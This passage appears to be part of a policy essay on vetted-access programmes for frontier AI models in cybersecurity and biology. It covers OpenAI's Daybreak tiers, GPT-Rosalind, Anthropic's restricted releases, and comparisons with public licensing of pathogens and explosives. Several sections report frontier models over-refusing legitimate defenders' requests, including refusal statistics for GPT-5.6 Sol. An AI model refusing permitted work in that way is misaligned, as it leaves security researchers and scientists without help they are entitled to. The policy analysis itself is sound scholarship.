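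A more precise classifier or a check on the user's profession can fix a rule that is too broad, but neither helps an adult whom the developer wants to protect from their own choices, because the developer already knows they are no danger to anyone else. Paternalism also insults users by implying that they can't judge what is good for them. A broad filter implies at most that the developer can't tell them from criminals, which is usually true.

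A rule can also shift from protecting people from others to protecting them from themselves without any change in its wording. Suppose a developer blocked nearly all biology questions because it lacked a precise classifier, as Anthropic did at first, then later built one and still refused to explain people's own test results to them. It could no longer justify the refusal by the risk from attackers, and if its remaining reason was that patients might misunderstand their results, it would be protecting them from themselves.

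## What do vetted-access programmes ask of users?

Vetted access gives approved users abilities that a developer blocks for everyone else. Unlike a filter, which treats a question the same way whoever asks it, vetting assesses the person or organisation asking. Developers can therefore end up judging something other than the danger that justified the check, such as whether an applicant's work is important rather than whether the applicant might hurt anyone.

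### The programmes now in force

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. By April the company was expanding it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders wanted the programme because frontier models kept refusing their requests.

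OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for work like code review and malware analysis. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security research. On OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% through Blue, because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore mostly spares defenders false alarms, and Red is the approval that matters for dangerous work.

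OpenAI was stricter with Astra, the model it had found to be at the Critical level. Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with full access included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to give Blue users the same access next. In November, Blue users still had Astra's standard safeguards and needed Red access to get fewer refusals, according to OpenAI's help pages.

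OpenAI has three programmes in biology, and it makes the decision in all of the programmes below.

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval unlocks | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue and Red | Individuals and organisations | Fewer cyber refusals; specialised models in Red | Sometimes another attempt; support staff can't override or explain the result |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | OpenAI's ordinary models for approved biology | The terms contain no appeal |
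| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations, and university laboratories in the US | Models specialised for biology, in two tiers | Applicants can contact support or reapply |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Research teams with defensive projects | Free use of GPT-Rosalind | No detailed feedback, but teams can submit a revised proposal |

GPT-Rosalind has two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that Discovery covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring, while Research supports frontier biology and requires a further review. Approval covers only internal work by authorised staff, so a company can't build the model into a product for outsiders.

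Anthropic began with a much smaller group, restricting Mythos to 11 organisations in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Organisations can now apply for the current version. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic aimed to compensate for weaker safeguards by checking a partner's trustworthiness and intended use, and it did not mention appeals.

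Google DeepMind has also vetted users, though not because of a capability threshold. In 2024 it released the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, to academics who requested them. It decided each request at its sole discretion and allowed only non-commercial use, a restriction that protects a business but does little to identify users who might be dangerous.

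Governments sometimes decide who gets access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). OpenAI complied but objected to this process becoming "the long-term default".

### What each check can predict

The programmes check an applicant's identity, institution, purpose, security practice and expertise. Each check can help show whether the applicant poses a danger to others, but some also measure how much the developer values the applicant's work.

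Identity checks resemble Mill's register of poison sales. Someone who has shown a passport has more reason to fear getting caught, although the passport doesn't show what they intend. Daybreak also rejects anyone under 18. Even if this reflects a judgement about teenagers' maturity, it need not be paternalist, because an immature user of a cyber model mainly puts other people's computers at risk. Individual applicants must also have a paid plan. Payment leaves a trail, but otherwise having a paid plan is a very weak predictor of danger.

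Granting access through an institution adds people who might notice misuse. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks organisations for channels to report misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees access. Organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover OpenAI's costs if third parties bring claims over use that breaks the terms, unless they are government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. That clause protects OpenAI, but it also gives a university a financial reason to supervise its staff.

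Institutions can still employ attackers. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a respected employer, a legitimate purpose and rare expertise, and would probably have passed every check described here.

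A user's stated purpose is useful evidence when the developer can check it. A vaccine institute that asks for help with vaccines is more credible than a shell company making the same request. Some purposes are dangerous even when the user is honest. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, so even a well-meaning expert can't get approval for it.

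OpenAI also judges whether the purpose is valuable. OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for GPT-Rosalind's research preview, required "legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit". For Daybreak, OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A biologist who studies an obscure fungus out of curiosity may offer no clear public benefit and still pose no danger. OpenAI can fairly choose the most useful projects for Rosalind Biodefense, because that programme provides free computing, much like a research grant. A test of merit needs another justification when a programme decides who is exempt from a safety filter. The developer could argue that it should accept some risk of misuse only in return for a public benefit, but then it is judging the value of the applicant's project and should tell the applicant so.

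Individual Daybreak users must sign in with a physical security key, and they lose access if they remove it. This requirement protects other people as well as the user, because a thief who took over the account would also get its reduced safeguards. It would be paternalist if only the user's own files were at stake, but the user can't accept the risk on behalf of the thief's other victims.

### Why expertise is a poor test by itself

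Expertise makes accidents less likely but deliberate attacks more likely to succeed, so admitting only experts could raise the risk of an attack. Suppose a malicious expert with an unfiltered model has a 1 in 20 chance of carrying out an attack, and a malicious amateur with the same model has a 1 in 2,000 chance. If experts and amateurs were equally likely to be malicious, a programme that admitted only experts would face 100 times as much risk of deliberate attack per person as one that admitted only amateurs. Its risk per person would be lower only if experts were more than 100 times less likely to be malicious.

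Experts may well be less likely to misuse the model, since someone who has spent ten years on vaccines has an obvious honest use for it. But expertise alone shows only that applicants could do what they say, or something worse, so it is most useful as support for a stated purpose.

These requirements don't measure whether applicants are fit to make decisions about their own lives, and none of the programmes claims that they do. A developer would be judging that fitness if it demanded a biology degree before explaining an experiment that could hurt only the person doing it. Such a rule would be most likely to affect amateurs, who are already ineligible for most of the biology programmes.

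### Three applicants

A virologist at an American university has a fairly clear route. If the university has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the virologist asks its administrator. Otherwise the head of the laboratory applies through an academic plan. A colleague in the next laboratory needs separate approval, because sharing a university email address doesn't extend an approval to other departments. The virologist may get only Discovery access at first, and moving to Research access takes another review. The process is slow, but the questions are mostly about supervision and purpose, which are relevant to the danger.

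In cybersecurity, a skilled independent researcher can apply alone, with a paid plan, a security key and an identity document. OpenAI has good reason to allow this, since independent researchers find many software flaws and often work from home. But the identity check can fail them. Alenezi, a self-described certified bug bounty hunter (someone companies reward for finding flaws), reports in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that the check kept failing and restarting. In *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant reports being rejected before the system had examined any document. Support staff confirmed that they could neither override nor explain the result. These are individual complaints and don't show how often the checks go wrong.

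The same researcher would find it much harder to get access in biology, where OpenAI vets organisations. Rosalind Biodefense accepts "other qualified research teams", which might include a few independent people with a good proposal. The difference between the fields is partly justified. Almost anyone who works with live viruses needs an institution's laboratory, so an applicant without one is more unusual. But a biologist who only analyses genetic data needs just a computer, so their lack of an employer is much less informative.

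Scientists at public-health laboratories in countries with few approved institutions probably fare worst. GPT-Rosalind has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) mentions a managed workspace for those without an enterprise account. However, the academic plan is only for universities in the United States. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, where OpenAI says it can't approve accounts under its current identity and eligibility requirements. This restriction reflects what the company can verify or is willing to support, and is not evidence that an applicant is dangerous.

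Some countries get access through their governments. DigitalToday reported in May that South Korea and Japan had joined the United States and Canada in OpenAI's government cyber programme, and OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government in September. These agreements protect many people, but they depend partly on diplomacy. They may also leave out the places where the model would be most useful, such as a small laboratory that is the first to see a new outbreak. An approved university or an international health body could vouch for such a laboratory, which would give the developer evidence about the people working there that doesn't depend on their nationality.

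Applicants can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. After a US government order in June barred access by foreign nationals, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it couldn't reliably apply the rule, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

### Is vetting the least restrictive option?

The case for vetting is that the alternatives are worse, because a developer that can't tell a virologist from an attacker must refuse both or help both. Vetting gives the developer information that a single question doesn't contain, so it can help most virologists without removing the filter for everyone.

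The earlier example, which uses invented numbers, illustrates how much this could be worth. A broad filter deprives each of 100,000 biologists of a tool worth $10,000 a year, and each of ten attackers would do an expected $50 million of harm without the filter. For simplicity, this version assumes that the filter stops all ten. The table compares other policies with keeping the filter for everyone, and ignores the cost of the checks.

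| Policy | Value to biologists | Expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter for anyone | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Vetting that admits 90% of biologists and two attackers | $900 million | $100 million | $800 million |
| Vetting that admits 90% of biologists and nine attackers | $900 million | $450 million | $450 million |

Good vetting is better than both alternatives, but in this example it has to stop more than two of the ten attackers to be worthwhile. Vetting that stops only one is worse than no filter. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks won't prevent all misuse, but an estimate of how many malicious applicants they stop would be more useful. A developer could estimate this by paying trusted people to apply with false identities and invented projects.

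The total also doesn't show who bears the losses. In the second row, the programme turns away 10,000 harmless biologists, who together lose $100 million a year. The programme is much harder to defend if they are nearly all the biologists in thirty countries than if they are a random tenth of the profession, although the total is the same.

Mill accepted a register of poison sales but rejected requiring a doctor's certificate, as too great a burden on honest buyers. Daybreak Blue is fairly close to the register, at least for people whose documents the system accepts. GPT-Rosalind's institutional application is closer to the certificate. This burden may be justified for the Research tier, where the model's help could be most dangerous, but it is harder to justify for reviewing literature or interpreting a routine protocol.

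### Established institutions and private discretion

Large organisations find these programmes easier to join because they already have compliance officers, security teams and lawyers who can review an indemnity clause, while a new company has to hire them before it gets the tool. If the tool makes research much faster, early members may pull further ahead and look even better qualified at the next review. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This partly addresses the problem by reducing costs, but it doesn't help applicants who fail an identity check.

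OpenAI also has a commercial interest in who gets access. It sells its own tool for finding software flaws, Codex Security, while deciding which other security firms may use its best models. There is no evidence that it has turned away a competitor for that reason. But its terms for biology access let it suspend a customer in its "sole discretion" and without a refund, so a rejected competitor would have trouble finding out whether competition was the reason.

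In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its procedures don't yet meet that standard. Applicants who fail verification can't find out which check they failed. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue accounts because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access.

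A developer could tell rejected applicants whether the problem was their document, their country, their stated purpose or something in their record. An honest person could correct most of these problems, and an attacker would learn little from being told. Developers do have a reason to keep the details secret, since a detailed explanation would teach attackers how to pass.

### How governments license pathogens and explosives

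Public licensing is often just as demanding, but it gives applicants more protection. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The FBI checks each person who will have access for disqualifications that Congress has written into law, such as a serious criminal conviction. Separate rules cover competence rather than trustworthiness, requiring training suited to handling the agent. A person denied access has 180 days to appeal in writing.

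Federal law on explosives goes further by requiring the government to license any applicant who meets the listed conditions and to decide within 90 days. An applicant who is refused can ask for a hearing and then take the case to a federal appeals court. European Union rules on the ingredients of explosives require authorities to consider whether an applicant has a demonstrable need and whether a weaker product would do. A hobbyist can meet that test without showing any benefit to the public.

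These systems also have costs. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) examined research on anthrax and Ebola after the United States tightened its rules in 2001 and 2002. Each published paper came to cost roughly two to five times as much. But the field grew, and research did not become concentrated around a few gatekeeper institutions. This is some evidence against the fear that vetting always entrenches the largest organisations, though generous new biodefence funding may have hidden the effect.

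The comparison is weakest on what the licence covers, because people need a licence to possess anthrax but not to read about it. If a government licensed questions about biology, it would learn what its citizens were reading. That is a good reason to limit public licensing to the most powerful tools, such as Astra's full cyber functions, and not to require a licence for ordinary biology questions.

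Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify which tier of access a system belongs in. They accept that developers can act faster by assigning tiers themselves, but then nobody verifies the result. Moving the decision to a public body doesn't guarantee fairness, as the government's control over early access to GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Applicants also need published criteria, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker. Developers could provide all three without waiting for a law, for example by paying for a shared panel of outside reviewers who could see the confidential evidence and order a new decision.
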